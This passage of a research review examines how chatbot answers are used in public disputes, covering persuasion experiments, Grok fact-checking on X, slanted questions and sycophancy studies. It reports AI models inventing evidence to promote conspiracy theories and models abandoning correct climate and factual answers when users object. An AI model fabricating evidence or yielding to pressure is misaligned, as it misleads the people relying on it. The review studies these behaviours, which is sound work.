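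Instructing an AI to make only true statements therefore protects people less than it seems to. Fact-checkers cannot mark an accurate claim as false, and Costello and colleagues worry that automated systems for detecting deception will have the same difficulty. Even when GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, most of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate.

The comparison between the two instructions has some weaknesses. The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average, so chance or age could account for some of the difference between 11.9 and 4.6. They did not preregister a separate plan for the third experiment and call its results exploratory. But debunking worked about equally well in both experiments, which might not have happened if one group were simply harder to persuade. The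 AI also made some false claims despite the accuracy rule, and these may have contributed to the 4.6 points.

A more basic limit is that the AI chose the facts, as the researchers instructed. The experiment shows how far a fluent, well-informed persuader can persuade people with mostly true claims. It provides little evidence of how often ordinary users pick facts from a chatbot's answers to mislead others, and neither the Facebook study nor the Twitter study covers people who quote chatbots selectively on X.

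In the first three experiments, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then had a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims from the first. In the second experiment, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level. The result is encouraging for correcting lies, but paltering could be harder to undo, because the correcting AI had instructions to find and rebut false claims, and a selective argument may contain none. A good reply would have to supply the missing facts, just as the suspicious reader of the supplement studies needs to see the other seven studies.

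The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 23.2 points when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, 20.9 with xAI's Grok 4 and 16.1 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A higher share of false claims did not make a model more persuasive. About 41% of Claude's supporting claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. These results are a poor guide to what later models will do because they vary so much between models of the same generation.

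People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and people who used it often were harder to persuade. Participants' politics made no reliable difference. This is a little surprising if motivated reasoning drives these effects, but the researchers had selected undecided people, who had the least reason to defend a side.

### What people said they would post

The 1,272 participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it. Each time, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share the post publicly. Five AI models judged whether each post argued for or against the theory. The researchers then counted the people who rated their likelihood of sharing above 50, separately for posts supporting the theory and posts opposing it.

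Debunking changed these posts much more than promotion did. After debunking, the share of participants who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 and 8.5 points respectively, but neither rise was quite statistically significant. That share did not clearly change with Gemini, and it fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which had mostly argued against the theory.

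In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, debunking changed sharing about three times as much as promotion did. This is a large gap, given that the two kinds of conversation changed belief by similar amounts. Across all the conversations the ratio was 28, but that figure is misleading because it includes the many in which GPT-5.2 would not promote the theory.

Changes in belief cannot explain the gap, which was just as wide among participants whose own belief had not moved towards the AI's side. Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately consider possible, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone who now finds a theory 65% likely may still not want to share it publicly. After a debunking conversation, the same caution gives people a reason to withdraw a post they had been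 willing to share.

If this holds outside the experiment, it counts against versions of the ammunition view in which people eagerly pass on whatever suits them. But the participants were undecided about their theories and only imagined posting. A committed campaigner might behave differently, because he has already taken a public position and may gain standing among his followers by defending it.

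The result also concerns invented evidence more than selected facts. The three models that promoted the theories made many false claims, and nobody wrote a post after talking with an AI under the accuracy rule. People who fear looking foolish have good reason to hold back a claim that others might expose as false. They risk much less by posting a true sentence from a respected newspaper or an accurate chatbot, so the caution that limited sharing in this experiment may do little to prevent paltering.

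## What people do with chatbot answers in public disputes

Costello and colleagues asked people to write imaginary posts, which cannot show how anyone behaves in a real argument with other people watching. Since March 2025, researchers have been able to observe this on the social network X, where anyone can type "@grok" under a post and ask a question. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, usually replies in the same thread, where others can read it. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million such requests in the last week of August 2025. People who ask under an opponent's post, unlike those who ask a chatbot in private, have an audience. They may want the answer for themselves, or they may want the opponent's followers to see it.

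### Asking to find out and asking to win

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. A language model sorted the requests by purpose, and two research assistants labelled 500 of them as a check. Mei and colleagues sorted 41,735 English exchanges from August to November 2025 by the role the user wanted Grok to play.

| Study | Category | What the user wants | Share |
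|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | Information request | General knowledge | 36.6% |
| Bobek and colleagues | Verification | To know whether a claim is true | 17.8% |
| Bobek and colleagues | Debate | Supporting arguments, a challenge to a view, or Grok's opinion | 12.5% |
| Mei and colleagues | Oracle | Information | 34.6% |
| Mei and colleagues | Advocate | Backing for the user's own side | 19.4% |
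| Mei and colleagues | Adversary | To argue with Grok | 12.2% |
| Mei and colleagues | Truth arbiter | A ruling on a disputed claim | 11.2% |

In both studies, the most common purpose is to find something out, but Mei and colleagues found much more arguing than Bobek and colleagues did. Mei and colleagues studied only English posts, from later months, and used different categories. Bobek and colleagues' "debate" category also includes harmless questions, such as whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer.

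Neither team could observe motives directly. Someone who asks "Is this true?" under an opponent's post may want to know, or may be calling the opponent a liar. The people who labelled exchanges for Mei and colleagues often disagreed about whether a user wanted information or something to use against an opponent. The shares in the table are therefore rough, and the true share of people asking in order to win could be higher or lower.

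Four in five requests in Bobek and colleagues' sample were replies within an existing thread, so most people were reacting to something another person had posted. Mei and colleagues found more fact-checking and argument deep in threads, and more requests for advice or creative writing at the start.

In the earlier sample, 76.8% of people asked Grok only once. Debate accounted for 10.3% of use among these people and 18.6% among returning users, who also made fewer requests to verify a claim. Returning users thus seem somewhat more argumentative, though even they mostly asked for other things. The sample covers the months right after launch, when many people were probably just trying Grok out.

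Politics made a larger difference. Users whose profiles centred on political identity or on patriotism and conservatism cast Grok as an advocate in about 31% of exchanges, compared with 19.4% overall. Mei and colleagues also saw users steer Grok towards their own view step by step. One asked it to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it applied to people named in the birthday book of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Another repeatedly asked for the names, ten at a time, of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19.

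The person making the list of names was on the side that the evidence supports, since vaccination does reduce the risk of dying from COVID-19. But a list of dead campaigners, like the headline about deaths among vaccinated people, could be accurate in every entry and still be poor evidence, because it gives no death rates to compare.

When Grok's answer went against them, some users argued with it. Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy) in Grok's replies. Grok often defended its answers and explained the facts again, and it changed its position when someone showed that it had relied on a bad source. Some of these users were correcting real gaps in Grok's knowledge of recent events, so arguing back is not always a sign of motivated reasoning.

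### Who asks which bot, and about whom

The largest study, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), covers only fact-checking. It uses 1,671,841 English requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and a rival bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after its launch, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, though some people asked it as a joke.

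*Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, March 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people a day were still asking Grok to check posts.

People's choice of AI fact-checker depended partly on their party. In a thread about the paper, Rand reported that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to have their posts checked. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters had done in earlier research.

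A Democrat who asks about a Republican's post may well be trying to prove an opponent wrong. That does not explain why Republicans ask about other Republicans' posts. They may have been unsure, hoped the bot would confirm something they liked, or seen more posts from their own side. The counts fit all of these explanations.

Asking a bot was also an unreliable way to settle an argument. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so each side could have quoted a bot in its favour. The other disagreements were milder.

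On a sample of 100 posts, professional fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Grok's ratings on X matched theirs 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time. When the researchers ran Grok 4 through xAI's interface for programmers, its agreement with the professionals rose to 64%. The weaker results on X therefore probably reflect the version of Grok deployed there, and they are weak evidence about newer models.

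In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues also tested whether such fact-checks change beliefs. Reading one made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that Grok had written the fact-check. Naming Perplexity did not produce this partisan difference.

This is some of the best evidence on what the public setting changes, because everyone on X knows which bot is answering. The debunking experiments mostly used an unfamiliar or unnamed AI in a private conversation. A Grok user who posts its answer to persuade an opponent is relying on a source that the two of them trust to very different degrees. This difference in trust can also help a critic of Musk, because a supporting answer from Musk's own chatbot looks like a concession from the other side.

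### The bot as judge

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, assembled about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. They concluded that people often call on Grok as an authority in heated political disputes, including those over Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and racial disparities. Their sampling method may have favoured busy and controversial threads, so the dataset is better evidence that people use Grok this way than of how often they do.

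In one thread, a user asked Grok which of three presidential candidates a Nigerian voter should choose, judging strictly by competence, capacity and credibility. Grok gave Peter Obi a narrow edge. Another user then said that anyone who could not appreciate this was an enemy of the nation. The facts in Grok's reply may all have been right, but facts alone don't determine how much weight a voter should give each quality. The question therefore has no neutral answer, and users who treat such a reply as a ruling are relying on the bot's reputation for neutrality.

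A judge should also treat both sides equally. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four language models from the Qwen and Llama families. The researchers rebuilt 5,376 Debate.org debates as conversations with a model, and ran nearly 150,000 further conversations with simulated users whose politics and arguments they controlled. They recorded whether the model challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified each argument.

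The models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. A model could produce this pattern just by preferring left-wing policies, so the researchers had users with different politics defend the same position. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it expands the state. The gap remained both in this test and when two opponents argued in the same conversation.

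The researchers did not test Grok, so these results do not show how it would treat the same users. The researchers could change the lean by training models further on political articles from Wikipedia or from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Depending on the articles chosen, this could largely erase the gap or reverse it.

People may also bring in a chatbot to avoid a fight. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that invoked Grok. The corrections concerned false claims about elections, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change, and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human-written corrections had drawn at least one personal attack on the person who made the correction, compared with none of the 50 made through Grok.

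The gap is striking, but Caramancion observed 100 replies and did not randomly assign people to one method or the other. People who call on Grok may be more polite or may choose calmer threads. The Grok group also included users who just asked whether a claim was true, which is less provoking than telling a stranger they are wrong. A fairer comparison would be between Grok's answers and both human questions and human assertions.

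The chance that a correction attracts a personal attack also depends on how many replies it gets. Suppose each reply has a 30% chance of being an attack. A correction with one reply then has a 30% chance of attracting at least one attack, while a correction with four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴), even though the audience is equally hostile. Corrections through Grok may have attracted fewer attacks simply because they drew fewer replies.

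Some of the hostility may also move to the bot. Caramancion counted only attacks on the person making the correction, not insults to Grok. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 7.9% of the exchanges criticised Grok's behaviour. Even so, a method that spares people abuse could encourage more of them to challenge false claims. Caramancion did not measure whether the people corrected in this way changed their beliefs.

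### Small audiences and late corrections

People who bring in Grok to impress an audience usually reach few people, because most of its replies are seldom seen. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample was displayed 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found that Grok's replies had a median of 20 views after two days, while the posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304.

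Grok's posts get fewer likes and replies partly because they appear late in the thread. People tend to ask Grok hours after the original post, when most readers have moved on. But when Migliarini and colleagues compared posts within the same conversation, leaving out the first post, Grok's still received about 8% fewer likes and 37% fewer replies than human posts. Grok had a higher average only on quote posts, in which a user shares a post with their own comment added. Its replies averaged 0.68 quote posts and human replies 0.55, though the margins of error overlap.

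Quote posts can carry an answer from a little-read thread to a much larger audience. If a user with a million followers shares one sentence of a Grok reply, that sentence may reach far more people than the full reply did. View counts for the original replies don't include this larger audience.

If such a post is misleading, a correction will probably come late. X relies on Community Notes, short explanations by volunteers that become public once contributors with different viewpoints rate them helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after a post, while Grok typically answered within three minutes of a request. In 85.7% of cases where a post eventually received a helpful note, someone had already asked Grok about it. Volunteers may also be losing interest. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that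 participation fell below its expected trend in the three months after Grok arrived.

### Faithful quotation of a wrong answer

In the best-documented cases of chatbot answers misleading the public, the chatbot was wrong and people repeated its answer accurately. In October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of a protest, and Grok's replies to users dated the footage to 2017. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* explains that the footage was new, and that the Community Note Grok cited was a proposal that had not passed review. Senator Ted Cruz and other prominent users accused MSNBC of lying, and Cruz later deleted his post.

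DW's *Fact check* (2025) reported that Grok had given wrong answers about images of malnourished children in Gaza. Mantzarlis lists other errors by Grok, about the Bondi Beach attack and American strikes on Iran, but adds that its assessments may be right more often than wrong over large numbers of posts and may improve with time.

Leading questions do not explain all such errors. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims it was preparing to report on. The chatbots still made multiple errors. Some accepted AI-generated political banners as real, and one treated a fake council poster as official.

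A senator who repeats a chatbot's wrong answer may be too eager to believe it, but he has not distorted it, so a more accurate chatbot would fix the problem. Better accuracy would not stop a user from taking a correct answer and leaving out the part that does not suit him.

### Selective quotation of a correct answer

No published study appears to have measured how often people quote only the part of a chatbot's answer that helps their case. Clear, documented examples of someone doing this with a correct answer are also hard to find, although it would be easy to do and the motive is obvious.

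Mei and colleagues come closest to measuring selective quotation. They saw users quote earlier Grok posts to support a point in an argument, but did not check whether those users had left out anything important. Their figure of 19.4% for the advocate role is not a rate of selective quotation, because it includes people who were right and quoted Grok fairly, and excludes anyone who copied an answer into another thread without calling on Grok again.

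A conversation in Migliarini and colleagues' data shows how little a user might need to cut from a correct answer to make it support their side. The user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury that some vaccines have used. Grok replied that they were usually mild, but added that some studies suggest its form of mercury may be more toxic in combination with another form, methylmercury. The user asked whether people have methylmercury in their bodies, and Grok said they can, mainly from eating fish. The user then asked whether the CDC was reliable, and Grok answered that its record was strong but not flawless.

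Without "usually mild" and "strong", those three answers read like a case against vaccines and the agency that recommends them. There is no sign that this user posted such a version, and the questions may have been sincere. But a campaigner could produce one by deleting a few words, and each remaining sentence would still be a genuine quotation.

Choosing among whole answers can have the same effect as cropping one. Futurism's *Thick as Thieves* reports that Musk publicly celebrated a Grok answer on whether the United States stands on stolen land, but that reporters who asked Grok about the subject got a very different reply. The replies could differ this much without Musk altering his, because a chatbot writes a new answer each time. A user can keep asking until a suitable answer appears, and many users asking once each will get a similar variety. If a bot gives a strange answer 2% of the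 time and 200 people ask, the chance that at least one of them gets a strange answer to post is about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

Some people use chatbot answers as evidence about the chatbot itself. In *Hijacking algorithmic bias*, Cohen and Toch (2026) studied conservative users of X who ran their own "experiments" on ChatGPT between February and June 2023 and posted the results to show that it was biased. The posts were often mocking or playful, and some users coordinated their efforts. Cohen and Toch argue that these users took the idea of algorithmic bias, which critics on the left had developed to describe harm to disadvantaged groups, and used it to advance a conservative agenda.

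A complaint about chatbot bias can still be true when people use it for political ends. Elbouanani and colleagues' results suggest that some language models treat left-leaning users more favourably. But a single posted answer is weak evidence, because readers cannot see how many times the user tried, how they worded the other attempts, or what the chatbot would have written about the opposite party. A fair test would involve asking matched questions about both sides many times and publishing every answer.

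People can also ask a chatbot for a one-sided answer instead of selecting parts of a balanced one. In *Ronaldo's a poser!* (2025), a study of online forum debates about Messi and Ronaldo, participants found ChatGPT's usual replies too neutral to win over opponents. Some told it to act as a professional debater or a Messi fan, or to attack a post they pasted in. When the replies were still too mild after several attempts, some added the aggressive parts themselves. People who can get a one-sided case on request don't need to crop a balanced answer, which may be one reason why documented examples of cropping are so scarce.

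In an older case, from 2024, people shared a video of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, answering questions about aluminium in the sky. They presented it as proof that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft. Lead Stories' *Fact check* (2024) pointed out that the questions already assumed the spraying was happening. Viewers of the video could hear those questions, but someone who posts only a screenshot of a reply can leave them out.

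Fact-checkers may also overlook cropped answers because they look for false statements. Deletion removes more of the evidence. When Mei and colleagues went back to Grok's replies after 48 hours, 15% were unavailable, and the user's question was also missing in most of the cases they inspected. Some users may delete an exchange when the answer embarrasses them and keep it when it helps them, but the researchers did not test this.

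X would be a good place to measure selective quotation because Grok's full replies stay public unless someone deletes them. Researchers could sample posts that quote Grok and compare each quotation with the full reply. They could then show some readers the quotation and others the full reply, and compare what the two groups conclude. This would show which omissions mislead readers and which only shorten the reply. The method would not work for screenshots of private ChatGPT conversations, because usually only the user and the company can see the rest of the exchange.

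## How the user's question shapes an accurate answer

In the debunking experiments, the researchers decided what the AI should do. Someone using a chatbot at home sets the task and may ask about only one side of a subject. If the answer covers only that side, the user can post it in full without having to cut anything out.

### Correct answers to half a question

Two people can ask about the same vaccines and each get a correct answer to their question that leaves out relevant information. One asks "What are the heart risks of COVID-19 vaccines?" and learns how many extra cases of myocarditis followed each dose, but gets no figure for infection to compare with. The other asks "How do COVID-19 vaccines protect the heart?" and learns that infection raises the risk of myocarditis less in people who have had a dose, but may not realise that the vaccines can inflame the heart at all.

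In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) used 21 studies with 9,906 participants to test how often this happens and how much it matters. In their explanation, people's existing beliefs influence the words they type, and search tools then return whatever is most relevant to those words.

For the first step, they asked 768 people to rate their beliefs on several topics and write search terms. The share of terms that leaned in one direction ranged from 9% on crime rates to 34% on the economic effects of the coronavirus. The terms tended to lean towards what people already believed, but only weakly, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

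In the second step, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two opposite searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad", and then asked their opinion. Some participants searched Google. In a separate experiment, 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to one of the same search terms. The table shows how much the two groups' opinions differed afterwards on three of the topics.

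| Topic | Gap after Google, in standard deviations | Gap after ChatGPT, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the other side. Its reply about caffeine's health benefits, for example, warned that too much could cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The two groups still came away with different opinions, so caveats don't fully offset a slanted question. They may have helped on nuclear energy, where the gap was much smaller than with Google, but the two experiments had different participants. The study also used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

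The content of the results, rather than the wording of the search, seems to have caused these gaps. When 251 people saw identical, balanced results but thought they came from a search for caffeine's risks, its benefits or both, their beliefs did not differ.

The gaps in the table overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers assigned people to opposite extremes of wording, while most people choose neutral words on their own. In a more realistic test, 751 people rated caffeine's effect on health, searched Google and rated it again. Half used their own words, and half had to type "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those using their own words, people who started one point more favourable to caffeine than others ended 0.64 points more favourable. With the broad wording, the figure was 0.55, so earlier beliefs carried over strongly even when everyone typed the same thing.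 Leung and Urminsky estimate that people's choice of words accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64 points, or about 7%.

A one-sided search can change what someone does. Researchers told 346 Dutch undergraduates to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Some 52% of those who had searched for benefits chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

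In four of the studies, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had worded their search to confirm what they already believed, and excluding them made little difference. Leung and Urminsky conclude that narrow searching is mostly unintentional. That conclusion calls for some caution because, on Kunda's account, people who want a particular answer usually feel that they are being fair. The researchers chose caffeine for many of the studies partly because people's views about it are easy to change, and they expect broader results to help less on topics where people actively resist changing their minds.

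### Broadening the answer

Searching more did not fix the problem. When the researchers prompted some of 130 people to search a second time, their final beliefs were as closely tied to their initial ones as those of people who searched once. Asking people beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their view worked better, cutting the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87.

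In the chatbot version of this test, 793 people typed their own question about how age affects mental abilities. ChatGPT was instructed to be as relevant and accurate as possible for half of them, and to give a balanced view covering pros and cons for the other half, so the change required no effort from the user. Both kinds of answer were about 250 words long. People who got the balanced answer viewed ageing more favourably, with an average rating of 3.98 against 3.40, and found their answer as useful and relevant as the other group did.

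Leung and Urminsky treat this difference as a sign that broader answers help people update their beliefs. But the test had no correct answer to compare the ratings with, so we can't tell whether a more favourable view of ageing is more accurate. An instruction to list pros and cons could also make an answer misrepresent the evidence when one side has little of it. The experiment does show that a chatbot can add the side the user did not ask about without seeming to dodge the question.

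### What people ask when they choose the words

People might ask a chatbot more slanted questions than they type into a search engine, because they write fuller and more personal sentences in conversation. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* with 115 Americans, who researched a disputed policy such as universal health care or student debt relief and then wrote a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, some used a chatbot that linked to its sources, and others used a chatbot without links. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

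With the search engine, questions leaning towards a person's own view outnumbered those leaning against it by only 1.5% of all questions. With the chatbots, the gap was 15% or 16%, and links to sources made no difference to it. Since people asked about three and a half questions each, the chatbot gap amounts to roughly one extra question leaning towards the person's own view for every two people.

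The slanted questions did not visibly change people's conclusions, as attitudes stayed much the same in every group and the essays were equally one-sided. But when participants then read two new articles, one on their side and one against, chatbot users agreed more with the article on their side by 1.8 or 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search engine users. The chatbot may have made its users less open to the other side, though it is odd that the effect appeared in their reactions to new articles and not in their own essays. No direct replication appears to have followed.

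A more recent study found that people took care to avoid slanted questions. *Patterns in the Use of ChatGPT for Information Validation* (Bruns, 2026) describes the research, which Evelyn Jonas presented at a conference in June 2026. About 50 Germans sceptical of nuclear power watched a video promoting it, which left them angry and alarmed. Jonas then asked them to research nuclear power with ChatGPT and any other tools they liked.

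These users were motivated and had a fresh reason to look for counterarguments, yet more than half of their prompts were neutral. Only a small share were attempts to find arguments for or against nuclear power. The users expected ChatGPT to tell them what they wanted to hear, so they worded their questions to prevent it. About half asked for sources, but they barely skimmed what they got, and few checked the answers elsewhere.

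The German participants knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than they would be alone. Still, the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most questions in Sharma's experiment were also neutral, as were most of the search terms Leung and Urminsky collected. Only a minority of queries seem to be slanted, though the share may be higher when people have an audience, as when they call on Grok in a public argument.

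Many political questions to chatbots involve no dispute. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of conversations in many languages, found that a substantial share of political use involves working with documents or dealing with institutions. Someone who wants help with a letter to a government office has less reason to prefer one set of facts than someone asking about a disputed issue.

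### What people learn from a chatbot and from a search engine

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that people who researched politics with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots mostly tell people what they already believe, because chatbot users should then have learned less. The question matters in practice, as their survey of 2,499 British adults suggests that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

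In the main experiment, 1,147 people in Britain rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated the statements again. Participants chose their own questions about the topics the researchers had selected.

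Doing research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less. In a statistical model, it widened the gap in belief between the two by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that figure by only 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13, and the result was similar for all three chatbots. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

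This is good evidence that freely chosen questions can still lead to accurate beliefs, but researchers had paid these participants to look something up, whereas people at home can choose not to. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them false, and some could choose whether to click to see ChatGPT 3.5's assessment of each one.

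ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, yet people who clicked to see its verdict were about 29 percentage points more likely to believe those 18 headlines than people who did not click. This difference does not show that the fact-checks caused the belief, because participants chose when to click and may have clicked mostly on headlines that already seemed plausible or that they hoped were true.

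A randomised comparison in the same experiment avoids this problem. Participants who had to read ChatGPT's verdicts became no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw no fact-checks, while fact-checks by humans improved judgement by 18 points. A likely reason is that ChatGPT recognised only 3 of the 20 true headlines, called 4 false and was unsure about the rest. A chatbot that can search the news should do much better, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

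### Questions that assume something false

A slanted question can leave out half of the truth or assume something untrue. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives paired examples for testing language models. "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" is neutral, while "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" assumes that they do harm. To answer the second question accurately, a chatbot has to reject that assumption and so contradict the user.

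Chatbots now often correct false claims in a user's question. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote questions using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. A user may therefore see the same false story corrected or repeated, depending on whether they use a chatbot or a search engine.

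Models that search the web can also go wrong because they write their own search terms. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with invented sets of documents that supported a right and a wrong answer equally. The researchers gave the model a hypothesis before it searched. A wrong hypothesis cut accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models. The models usually adopted the wrong answer rather than hedging. Correct suggestions from the user generally made them more accurate.

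The models also seemed to fail at different points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol tended not to retrieve the evidence against the hypothesis. Qwen3-Next retrieved it but tended not to open it. GLM-5, MiniMax and Anthropic's Haiku opened it and still went wrong. The first failure resembles people's narrow searches and may have an equally innocent cause. The search tool matched words, and the documents on each side used different vocabularies, so a model that reused the user's words would mostly find documents on the user's side.

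What users say about themselves before asking a neutral question can strongly affect the answer. The campaign group Global Witness began its conversations with chatbots by introducing one of two invented users. One liked scientists and followed mainstream news. The other disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous, doubted that COVID-19 was real and preferred online influencers, according to The Nerve. Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) reports that chatbots steered the sceptical user towards climate denial, although his introduction had not mentioned the climate. However, few people begin a chat by explicitly listing what they distrust.

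### Correct answers that give way

A user who dislikes a correct answer can also argue with it. For a report presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London tested how AI models respond when users do this. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook climate questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and made-up evidence.

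All 15 models yielded to the user on some answers, and a few endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports in *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Neither account names the models, so readers cannot tell whether the ones they use were tested.

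About eight in ten of the answers that changed, not of all correct answers, did so at the first objection. If accuracy fell by about 33 points in all, and four-fifths of that drop came at the first objection, then that objection overturned the correct answer to roughly a quarter of the questions. This is still a serious failure, because the user had given no reason for objecting.

Giving way to evidence is different, because a model that never changed its answer could not learn from a user who knew more than it did. But a model may be unable to check a study that a self-described expert cites. It would also need to judge whether the evidence contradicts the claim, and models are worse at this than at recalling facts. The strongest systems in the report were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim.

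The results look worse than those Mei and colleagues found on X, where Grok often defended its answers. But the climate researchers were deliberately trying to undermine the answers, whereas most people on X asked once and didn't follow up. Persistence probably matters, since Elbouanani and colleagues found that models became more receptive to a user's arguments over repeated turns. They also found that the user's apparent expertise mattered more than rhetorical style.

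Milder pressure reduces accuracy less. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a single sentence, such as "I believe the answer is No," to each of 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese searches. They tested Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, each with and without reasoning (working through a problem before answering). When the stated belief was wrong, accuracy fell in five of the six cases, by at most 5.2 percentage points.

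That small fall is the net result of much larger changes in both directions. Without reasoning, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain". Its overall accuracy held up only because other answers became correct. Reasoning made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "uncertain", but more likely to side with the user when they were initially uncertain. With reasoning on, Qwen adopted the user's mistake in 56.1% of such cases.

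Telling the models to judge the facts independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not improve DeepSeek's or Doubao's. Some of the answers that stopped agreeing with the user's mistake became uncertain instead of correct.

A chatbot that falls back on saying it is unsure may strengthen belief in a false claim, even though it has said nothing false. In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, when ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, participants who had to read its verdict were 9 points more likely to believe the headline than those who saw no fact-check. Someone who wants a claim to be true may take "I can't confirm this" as permission to go on believing it. The experiment included only two such headlines, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

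### Whether an agreeable chatbot makes people more certain

An answer that agrees with the user can look like independent confirmation, even though the chatbot may only be repeating the user's own opinion. In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues found that those using a chatbot biased towards their existing view asked even more one-sided questions than those using a neutral one. This could create a loop in which a slanted answer prompts another slanted question.

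In a follow-up experiment with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to support whatever each person already believed about an issue. Average belief in true and false statements changed about as much as with the standard version.

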